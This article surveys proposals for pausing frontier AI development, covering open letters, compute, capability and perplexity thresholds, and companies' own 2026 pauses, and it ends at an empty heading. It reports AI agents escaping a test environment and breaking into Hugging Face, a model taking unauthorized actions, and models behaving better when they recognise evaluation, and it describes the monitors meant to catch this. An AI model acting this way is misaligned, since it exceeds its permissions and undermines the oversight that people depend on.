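# Temporary moratoria on frontier AI development tied to safety research and public consultation

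## What a temporary moratorium on frontier AI is, and who has called for one

A temporary moratorium on frontier AI stops work on the most capable general-purpose AI models until a set date or until certain conditions are met. Supporters want independent researchers to use that time to work on making the next models safe, and they want the public to have a say in whether development should resume. The best-known proposal is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published that March by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The letter asked for a halt of at least six months, but the companies continued their work. In 2026 several new proposals appeared, some from the people who build the models, and the word "pause" came to cover proposals that differ greatly in what they would stop and for how long.

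### How companies build a frontier model

To build a new model, a developer first buys or rents many thousands of specialised chips and links them in data centres so that they can share one large calculation. Engineers measure the amount of calculation, called "compute", in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Before the main training run, researchers test designs and mixtures of data on small models.

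The next stage is pretraining, which is the longest and most expensive according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. It predicts what comes next in fragments of text, and after each batch the training software adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. Weeks or months of this give the model its basic abilities. The developer then owns a file that a thief could copy.

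Later training turns the raw predictor into something useful. Staff show the model examples of good answers, reward it for solving mathematics or programming problems, and train it to refuse certain requests. They can repeat this training on the same pretrained model, so its abilities may keep growing well after pretraining ends. Employees usually use the new model before customers do, partly to write software for its successor. Finally, the company releases the model, either through a service it controls or by publishing the weights, which nobody can take back.

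A moratorium could interrupt this sequence at any point. Stopping only release would still let a company use the finished model internally to build the next one, and stopping only pretraining would let later training continue. Internal use has become a larger concern since 2023 because developers now take seriously the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same.

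### The parts of a moratorium

Any moratorium proposal can be divided into five parts: scope, trigger, length, work and exit condition. The scope is the activity that stops and the models it covers. Drafters can set the scope with a compute threshold (a limit on the compute used in training) or a capability threshold (a limit on what a model can do in tests). The trigger is whatever starts the halt, such as a date, an accident or a worrying test result. Many proposals give only a minimum length. The work is what researchers, regulators and citizens do during the halt, and without it the halt would only delay development. The exit condition is what must be true, or which date must pass, before development resumes. Whoever judges that condition can also prolong the halt, so the choice of judge matters about as much as the condition's wording.

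A permanent ban sets no condition for ending. In a delayed release, the developer keeps an existing model from customers but may go on using it and training others. Pacing slows the growth of capabilities without stopping it, for example by capping compute or spacing out new models. These distinctions are less clear in practice, since a ban that ends only when scientists agree on safety is formally a moratorium but could last for decades.

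In US politics, "AI moratorium" has also meant a freeze on state AI laws, which restricts legislators rather than developers. In 2025, members of Congress proposed barring states from enforcing their own AI rules for ten years.

### The open letter of March 2023

In a letter dated 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The proposal allowed existing products to stay on the market and other AI research to continue.

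During the six months, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared, externally audited safety protocols, strict enough to make any system that followed them safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Researchers were to focus on making existing models more accurate, interpretable and robust. Developers and policymakers were to speed up the creation of new regulators, the tracking of large pools of compute, watermarks for synthetic content, an auditing profession, liability for harm, public funding for safety research, and institutions able to absorb the economic and political disruption. The proposal also made the democratic argument that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", but it included no vote, consultation or citizens' assembly through which anyone else could make them.

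A week later, Kahn (2023) reported in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* that more than 1,100 people had signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The institute counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May. Some early names were false. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the text had leaked before publication and that pranksters or opponents had added the names of people who never signed.

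The letter drew immediate criticism from opposing sides. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, called the moratorium "a terrible idea". He wrote that AI was already helping people in education, health care and food, and that only governments could enforce a halt, which would mean officials stopping a technology they did not understand. The linguist Emily Bender objected that the letter fed the hype about all-powerful machines. In her view, the harms were the concentration of power in human hands, the oppression that the systems reproduce, and damage to the information ecosystem and to nature. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, suspected that the letter would help the companies it was supposed to restrain. Kahn noted that the letter neither defined a model's "power" nor gave a method for verifying that anyone had stopped.

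Ng's point about useful applications was weak against this proposal, which left existing systems in use, but his point about enforcement was much stronger. The institute answered that the laboratories probably wanted a pause but felt unable to take one while competing, so a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure. It did not explain how to obtain that commitment. It had a better reply about the missing definition, which was that most researchers regarded training compute as a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply to training runs above a compute threshold. It told Bender and Narayanan that work on present harms and work on future harms are compatible.

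The main difficulty was the length of the pause. When asked whether other countries would overtake, the Future of Life Institute replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, but it also conceded that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer". Both answers may well be right, but together they imply that the pause would end before the work it was meant for was finished. The words "at least" left room for an extension, though the letter did not specify who would decide on one or by what criteria.

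None of these calls led to a moratorium. MIT Technology Review's *Six months on from the pause letter* (2023) said of the pause, "Well, that didn't happen, obviously." Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) found that development was speeding ahead, but credited the letter with making it normal to voice deep fears about AI in public. A year after publication, the institute's director, Aguirre (2024), wrote in *The Pause Letter* that it had more than 30,000 signatories and complained that the companies had if anything sped up. As positive developments, he cited President Biden's executive order on AI, the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries promised to cooperate on safety, and the European Union's AI Act. That these followed the letter is weak evidence that it influenced them, particularly for the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021. The claim that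 the letter changed the public mood is easier to defend.

### A condition instead of a date

The institute's next proposal had no fixed end date. On 22 October 2025, it published a one-sentence statement for signature (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and also "strong public buy-in". Agreement among experts would therefore not be enough to lift the prohibition if the public refused.

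The signatories were unusually varied. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* listed the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck alongside the Democratic foreign-policy expert Susan Rice, and suggested that Bannon and Beck were included to appeal to President Trump's movement. Bengio signed again, as did Geoffrey Hinton, with whom he shares computing's Turing Award. More than 1,000 people had signed the statement at its launch, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. The count later reached 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition.

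Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who signed both this text and the 2023 letter, denied that it was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and regarded it as a demand for adequate safety measures. It does differ from a usual moratorium in that it covers a kind of system that did not yet exist, so it would not have halted any training run on the day it was published. The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, while the press release, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, as the institute's website now dates it, has "most cognitive tasks". Under either wording, a developer could confirm that a system was superintelligent only by testing it after building it. A working prohibition would need a threshold that applies earlier,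 based on compute or test results, and the statement has none.

Neither half of the condition has a defined measure. The "broad" consensus would have to emerge from a field that was split at the time over whether the danger was real at all. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, considered today's language models overrated and accused Amodei, who leads the AI company Anthropic, of intellectual dishonesty for warning about systems he was building himself. The institute offered a US poll as evidence of public opinion. In it, 64% of respondents wanted no superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% supported robust regulation and 5% supported the existing, unregulated course. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The figures Hardin gives do not support that reading, since people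 who decline to endorse unregulated development may hold different views about a race. They do suggest that the public half of the condition was unmet in 2025, though the poll came from the campaign's own organiser.

### Asking for brakes

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement released in July, was eventually signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic founders. They say the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and warn that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. Society, they write, "may need the option to buy time". They argue that no company or country will slow down alone under present competition, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They therefore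 ask the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools, both technical and political.

The signatories want governments to be ready to slow AI progress, but leave open whether they should. The statement is not a call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* and Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* both point out, and it contains no scope, date or trigger. This probably explains why so many people signed, since their personal comments differ widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI believes the world must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but he signed because he prefers a planned approach to panic in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI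 does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they will not sprawl. Ilya Sutskever, who heads Safe Superintelligence, warns that the effort will work only internationally and that a bad version could make matters worse.

The companies' replies were warm but noncommittal. OpenAI wrote that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", The Business Times reported that day in *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Anthropic pointed to its research on recursive self-improvement, published in June, when it had called on the major laboratories to consider a coordinated pause. In 2023 outsiders had guessed that the laboratories wanted to slow down but could not. Now some of the laboratories' most senior people had signed a text describing the same problem, which makes that account more credible but also gives each company a reason to continue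 until a government acts.

### The call for a global moratorium

In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a repository of AI software. In early September a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI might wipe out humanity this decade. On 12 September Amodei called on companies to coordinate a slowdown, and his rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him, according to The Straits Times' *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI*. Two days later Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, wrote to states and developers, lamenting the world's reliance on "a small number of powerful companies".

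On 21 September, 22 government leaders, including those of Germany, Canada and Australia, called for mandatory testing before deployment, shared incident reporting and perhaps a new UN institution, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The institution could set standards and convene states when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. The leaders did not call for a moratorium, and The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* observed that they did not outright propose a slowdown. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) of the Future of Life Institute welcomed such calls and asked for practical solutions.

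On 29 September, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts called on governments to impose an immediate global moratorium on the development, financing and sale of frontier AI and to begin negotiating a binding treaty. They also called on companies to stop developing, deploying and selling it at once, and on investors to pause their funding and disclose their exposure. The organisations work on digital rights, labour, racial and gender justice, education and the environment. The count comes from the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. The text of the call is in *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), published by Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press-freedom group that joined the call.

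The halt would last until five conditions hold:

- independent bodies assess and certify advanced models before release, with working containment and shutdown mechanisms;
- companies disclose what they spend on development and on safety, together with serious incidents and failed tests;
- companies carry out continuing human rights and environmental checks, with civil and criminal liability that extends to executives;
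- governments prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including recursive self-improvement that could outrun containment;
- strict controls apply in critical sectors, health and finance among them.

The scope is far wider than that of the 2023 letter. It includes financing and sale, and it covers any "advanced or autonomous" model with the potential for severe or widespread harm. The definition has no threshold, so a regulator would first have to decide whether it includes products already in daily use. The conditions for lifting the moratorium are mostly laws, so its end depends more on legislators than on scientists. One of these conditions, a prohibition on uncontrollable capabilities, would stay in force after the moratorium ends. There is no provision for public consultation here either, although the signatories object strongly to companies deciding how much danger the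 public should accept.

In 2023, Bender cited present harms as a reason to distrust talk of a pause. But the organisations calling for a moratorium in 2026 cite fraud, surveillance, weapons, misinformation and the loss of entry-level jobs as grounds for one, in the same paragraph as the threat to humanity's existence.

### Where the parties stood in early December 2026

By then the companies' leaders had moved closer to the campaigners without joining them. On 30 November Amodei published a second essay on pacing and announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to January. He wrote that voluntary steps would not be enough. According to UA.News, he wanted federal law to require outside testing, as well as risk assessments before each training run and before internal use. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access as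 employees, would check compliance. The law would also restrain recursive self-improvement and limit the development of the most powerful models. His proposals include a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, at least at first, in which a developer may not use a significantly stronger new model to improve the next one. This amounts to a small, recurring moratorium, narrow in scope, that is triggered by the end of a training run and that a regulator may extend.

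Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman responded within hours. They proposed a flexible ceiling on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, which would rise as safety methods improve. UA.News said in the Chinese edition of its article, *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, that they had not specified the government's role or the consequences for a company that breaks the rule. Leaders of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for limits, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Axios.

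David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, dismissed Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, in which a leading firm writes rules that keep competitors out. His suspicion had some basis, because in October a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress had leaked, and one of the company's lobbyists publicly promised to revise it, particularly on whether federal rules would override state laws. In the November essay, Amodei wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. The economist Alex Tabarrok, whom UA.News also cites, doubts the capture theory because capture tends to happen slowly and in private, whereas the argument over AI was loud and public and took place before a wary electorate.

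Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, saw no need for the industry to slow down. President Trump had been sceptical of the September appeals, and neither the United States nor China signed the 22 leaders' call.

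## What stops and what may continue

When Anthropic postponed its next flagship model in November 2026, it stopped only the pretraining run. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that smaller research projects continued, and UA.News noted Amodei's admission that they would make up part of the lost time. The organisations that called for a global moratorium in September wanted to stop far more, including the financing and sale of frontier models. A drafter who wants a moratorium between these two has to decide on each activity separately, because developers can improve a model in several ways and will put more effort into whichever ones are still allowed.

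### Five activities

Stopping large pretraining runs prevents the creation of new base models, the raw predictors that developers turn into products. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the hard-to-predict abilities arise during pretraining, and that later training and clever prompting mainly draw them out. If he is right, a pretraining halt takes effect before these abilities emerge. Large runs are also hard to hide, since they need thousands of expensive, specialised chips. But a pretraining halt does not affect base models that already exist, including any that a developer finished just before the halt and has not disclosed.

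Those models can still improve a great deal. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator thezvi found little difference between the pretraining scores of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. On this reading, nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later training and the shift to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. If so, a rule that froze base models at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed most of that progress.

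Halting further training of existing models as well would stop developers from making them more capable that way, but it would also block safety work that relies on the same techniques. Developers use them to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests and to correct bad behaviour discovered after release. An exemption for such work would be hard to apply, because training that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully also makes it more useful. Even a complete stop on training would leave people free to get more out of a model with better prompts and better software around it.

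Research on better methods is the least visible of the activities. A ban would slow the growth in what a given amount of compute can do, but ideas spread through papers and conversation, and researchers can test some of them on a few chips. The ban's scope is also hard to define. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) defines capability work as any computing that helps make models more capable, even if it also serves safety. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering data, training stronger models, and using models internally to support this work. It excludes serving customers, checking for misuse, and safety research that has little effect on capabilities. Dean and Larsen concede that they have no crisp definition and that there are many borderline cases. Serving customers is one, since a company can train its next model on the answers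 its current model gives them.

Dean and Larsen would slow capability research but let it continue, which makes their proposal pacing and not a moratorium. In their illustrative figures, capability work takes up 66% of a company's compute without pacing. With pacing, it takes up 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers, so harmless uses of existing models can continue.

A ban on using a new model inside the company stops that model from helping to build its successor. In September 2026, OpenAI's research organisation already used 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Older models would remain available for this work, so the ban would remove only the speed gained from the newest model. A strict ban would also keep the best tool from safety researchers, which is why Amodei's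 proposed waiting period exempts safety work.

A halt on public release protects outsiders from misuse. It also stops companies that would have published a model's weights from making a mistake nobody can undo. It does least about dangers that arise before release. It would not have stopped the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they escaped during testing. A long halt would also widen the gap between what companies have built and what the public knows about, which is a problem for a moratorium meant to give the public a say.

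### Limits on compute

A developer can estimate the compute of a training run before starting it. For an ordinary language model, the usual estimate is six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight for each token (a word fragment that the model reads or predicts). A model with one trillion weights that trains on 17 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or roughly 10^26 FLOP. An official can compare that figure with a limit, and the developer can tell whether the run would exceed it before spending the money.

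The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, has drafted a treaty with two limits on training compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones free. By the paper's figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the treaty would rule out new runs on the scale of models that anyone could download in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious upper limit because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and because they consider a limit that is too high much worse than one that is too low.

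Any fixed compute limit becomes less restrictive as training methods improve. Suppose a moratorium caps training runs at 10^26 FLOP, and better methods make a given amount of compute r times as effective each year. After t years, a run at the cap would achieve as much as a run of r^t × 10^26 FLOP using the methods available when the moratorium began.

| Improvement in methods per year | Worth of a capped run after six months | After one year | After two years |
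|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.7 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^26 |
| 6 times | 2.4 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 | 36 × 10^26 |

The rates of three and six are illustrative assumptions, and the true rate could lie outside that range. Researchers infer the rate by comparing how much compute older and newer models needed to reach the same score, so their estimates depend on which score they choose and whether they count gains from later training. The moratorium would also change the rate, though it is hard to predict in which direction. Developers could not use large runs to check whether an improvement still works at full scale, but they would have spare researchers and chips to look for more improvements. Pachocki thinks it conceivable that AI systems will produce an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, in which case past rates would be a poor guide.

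The longer the pause, the more this uncertainty matters. If the yearly rate is anywhere between 2 and 10, a run at the cap after six months would be equivalent to one 1.4 to 3.2 times as large at the start of the pause. After two years, the range would be 4 to 100 times. The six-month pause of the 2023 letter could have relied on a fixed cap, but the regulator of an open-ended prohibition would have to keep lowering it. To keep the limit equally strict for two years in the example, the regulator would have to lower the cap from 10^26 to about 1.1 × 10^25 at the slower rate or 2.8 × 10^24 at the faster one. Each reduction would bring more developers under the rule.

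The low limit in the draft treaty has the same problem. If methods kept improving at these rates, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match DeepSeek-R1's training after about fifteen months at the slower rate and nine at the faster. Scher and colleagues expect permitted models to become more capable, perhaps much more, even before such an agreement could take effect. The draft therefore allows governments to change the thresholds, and it also restricts research on methods.

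### Limits on capability

A capability threshold is tied directly to the abilities people fear. OpenAI sets such thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous abilities. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack on its own. The company concluded the model was below the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities, and cautioned that benchmark thresholds cannot capture everything.

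However, by the time a company learns such a result, it already has the model. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) collects cases from spring 2025. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks, and Anthropic put stricter security in place for Claude Opus 4. Both companies still released their models. Newman and colleagues want government, academia and civil society to help set and oversee the thresholds, and want everyone involved to learn to refuse a release.

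Companies can also write thresholds so loosely that no result would ever trigger them. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this complaint about OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement. A model reaches that level if it works as a superhuman research scientist or produces a generational improvement in models at five times the normal speed. The post contrasts this with Anthropic's twofold threshold, and objects that OpenAI never defined a generation and judges the result itself. It proposes halting when a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months, as measured by the research organisation METR and judged by an independent body. This threshold would be much clearer but expensive to test, because the evaluators would need a large stock of tasks that take people months, and would have to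 know how long people need for them.

Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on the compute that companies use for capability work. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would let regulators block the training or deployment of models beyond a certain capability level unless safety had improved to match. He gives no specific thresholds and would let a qualified agency set them.

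Blocking training requires a forecast of what a system will do, because the system cannot yet be tested as it could be before deployment. Altman called for a similar standard at the UN Security Council in September, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. He said that developers should not train a system without a strong case that it will remain under human control. A developer can base that case only on smaller or older models, so it depends on how well the developer can predict from them what the next model will do.

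### Pachocki's thresholds

Pachocki's proposal of November 2026 uses a quantity that developers can track while a model is still in training. They take a text the model has not seen and record the probability p that the model gives to each actual next token. The average of −log p over the text is the log-perplexity, which engineers also call the loss. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, and a lower value means the model predicts the text better. If a model gave every correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity would be 2, as though it were always choosing between two equally likely options.

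On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 has a log-perplexity of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Pachocki links these seemingly small steps to large changes in what the models could do. GPT-3.5 held fluent conversations, GPT-4 could reason productively in writing, and the model at 0.76 began to solve mathematical problems that had been open for years. He stresses that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which score.

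He expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. He would like developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not go past it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of such a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The first limit would in effect be a moratorium, and further limits would follow.

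A perplexity cap has a major advantage over a compute cap because better training methods do not weaken it in the same way. A developer who finds a more efficient way to pretrain needs fewer chips to reach the limit, but the limit still applies. For this reason, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, considers perplexity much better than compute alone, though perhaps not exactly the right measure for pacing.

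Pachocki himself lists several weaknesses. Companies train on different data and test on different texts, so their scores are not comparable. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI's test set is a snapshot of its own code. Rivals could not run their models on it unless OpenAI shared it. Scores also depend on how each company's software splits text into tokens. No text is perfectly predictable, and nobody knows how low the score can go. Near the lowest possible score, a tiny gain could mean a large jump in ability, so equally spaced limits would not be equally cautious. Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on existential risk, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

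These problems look solvable if companies cooperate. A more serious problem is that perplexity does not reflect the effects of later training. Written reasoning greatly increases what a model can do but leaves its perplexity unchanged. The cap would therefore have to rely heavily on the "other measurements", which Pachocki has not specified. Other laboratories have not published comparable figures, and Hindustan Times asks whether Anthropic or the developers of open-weight models would accept such a cap.

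### A limit relative to people

Pachocki wants limits until developers can understand and monitor their models. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman instead argue for stopping because they think even a perfectly aligned system, one that behaves exactly as intended, could slip beyond human control if it were far more intelligent than people. If so, better alignment alone would not be enough to lift the limit. Altman would let the limit rise as human capabilities and confidence in safety measures grow, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

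Altman and Brockman combine this ceiling with a series of capability thresholds. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. At the first threshold, these safeguards should focus on monitorability, meaning whether people can follow what a model is doing. Altman and Brockman see perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as the most promising basis for the thresholds.

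It is unclear how perplexity could measure a model's distance from human intelligence. Pachocki gives no human score for comparison, and a score of 0.70 on OpenAI's code does not show how far a model is ahead of a person. A model may also be well ahead in mathematics and behind in other work, so setting a single ceiling requires deciding which abilities count and how much. Altman calls the limit "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, and wants society to decide how much smarter than people AI should become. Until somebody supplies a scale, a moratorium would have to rely on the thresholds in practice.

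OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested that leading developers might agree to limit how fast capabilities grow each year. It also proposed an international authority for projects above a threshold of capability or compute, and said work below that threshold should stay free of licences and audits. By November 2026 the company had added a candidate measure and published its own scores, but it had not put a number on the limit.

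### Stopping early or late

If nobody can foresee what a training run will produce, the safe time to stop is before it starts. The published scores support the premise that nobody can. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI development, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which points on OpenAI's scale. A finished model with a dangerous ability is a hazard from the first day, because employees can use it and thieves can copy it. Tests may also become less trustworthy. Pachocki expects today's main methods of auditing alignment to degrade further and models to become more aware that they are being evaluated. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

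One argument against a broad halt is that it also stops a great deal of harmless work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he expects AI to advance medicine and science and reduce poverty. He also believes that careful companies can build it safely. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would mean giving up useful capabilities. Unpredictability does not by itself show that the next model will be dangerous, since the benefits of a training run are also hard to foresee. The surprise at 0.76, for example, was a series of mathematical results.

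This reply is strong against broad halts, such as a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP or the September call to stop development and sale altogether. It is much weaker against a halt on only the few largest pretraining runs, which would leave existing products and most research in place. Even that halt would postpone whatever good the next models would have done, and the loss would grow with every month.

Anyone who favours stopping late must explain who will notice the danger in time. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei expects to recognise this and then act on it. The objection is fair, and it applies to any developer that judges its own models while rivals continue development. Independent testers would help, unless the models behave differently under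 test. Amodei has moved some way towards earlier action. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up, which means acting before a test has failed.

A middle option is to pause training partway. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can stop at an agreed score, let outsiders examine the model, and then decide whether to resume. Nobody would have to predict the finished system's abilities, and small projects could continue. But later training can bring out abilities that a raw base model doesn't show, so evaluators would have to do some of that training themselves before judging the model. The pauses would also have to be close enough together that a surprise between them did no irreparable harm, and no one yet knows how close that is.

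## Pauses that AI companies imposed on themselves in 2026

So far, developers have decided for themselves how early to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their work more than once in 2026, and these pauses are the closest that frontier AI development has come to a moratorium. Both had published rules about when they would stop, but the rules played a smaller part in these pauses than one might expect.

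### Promises to stop

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it presented as the first public commitment of its kind. The company committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm until it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. By late 2025 twelve companies had published such documents, usually called safety frameworks. Under a well-made framework, if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of dangerous ability, the company must have a matching level of protection or stop.

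*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was a clear policy of pausing development until safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored highest on it, with 50% each, and the other eight scored 25% or less.

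Even the best clauses had gaps. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at its Critical level but did not address withdrawing a model already in use. Meta would stop only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it could continue if a rival had an equally dangerous model. xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut a system down. At OpenAI and Anthropic, senior executives made the final decision. These grades apply to published text, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest.

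Anthropic's policy also said the company might lower its own requirements if a competitor developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that doing so would add little to the total risk. In February 2026 the company removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. It explained the change at length, whereas xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Stelling and colleagues, weakened their frameworks without explanation. Outsiders could never have enforced Anthropic's commitment, so its removal may make little practical difference, but they can no longer cite it to press the company to pause. Legislators also lose a precedent, since it is easier to require what a leading developer already says it will do.

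Within nine months of dropping the promise, Anthropic had frozen, paused or delayed parts of its own work three times.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gives two main reasons for the company's first halt: the July break-in at Hugging Face, and preliminary evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might reach the Critical level for cyber capabilities.

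Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI suspended the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever the models could run code or reach the internet. It then halted reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of later training, for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold longer, and OpenAI later reported that this run had restarted on 28 August. Smaller training runs continued, as did some Astra work that met the new security rules. However, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting. OpenAI did not announce a halt to pretraining.

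Engineers used the time to isolate untrusted code more strongly, cut research systems off from the internet and extend monitoring. In the new system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI's teams "are expected to pause the activity". Fortune (2026) described this pause as automatic, but OpenAI did not. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers.

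OpenAI decided on restarts one workload at a time and moved safety research to the secured systems first. It wanted more evidence of alignment before restarting the largest run but did not specify how much. In a separate case, it used a more concrete test before redeploying a model built for long tasks inside the company. It replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new monitoring switched on. The monitors caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. An outside evaluator could repeat such a test, although it only covers failures the company already knows about.

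The August halt also exposed a weakness in OpenAI's promise to stop at the Critical level. On 7 August the company determined that Astra *may* have critical cyber capabilities. It responded with stricter controls and continued the work that met them. A promise tied to a threshold gives a company little guidance while it is unsure whether its model has crossed that threshold, and the uncertainty could last a while because these capabilities are hard to measure.

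Two independent testing organisations, one of them METR, published their own analyses of what went wrong in the July incident, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI did not describe any outside approval for resuming training.

### Anthropic's training environments

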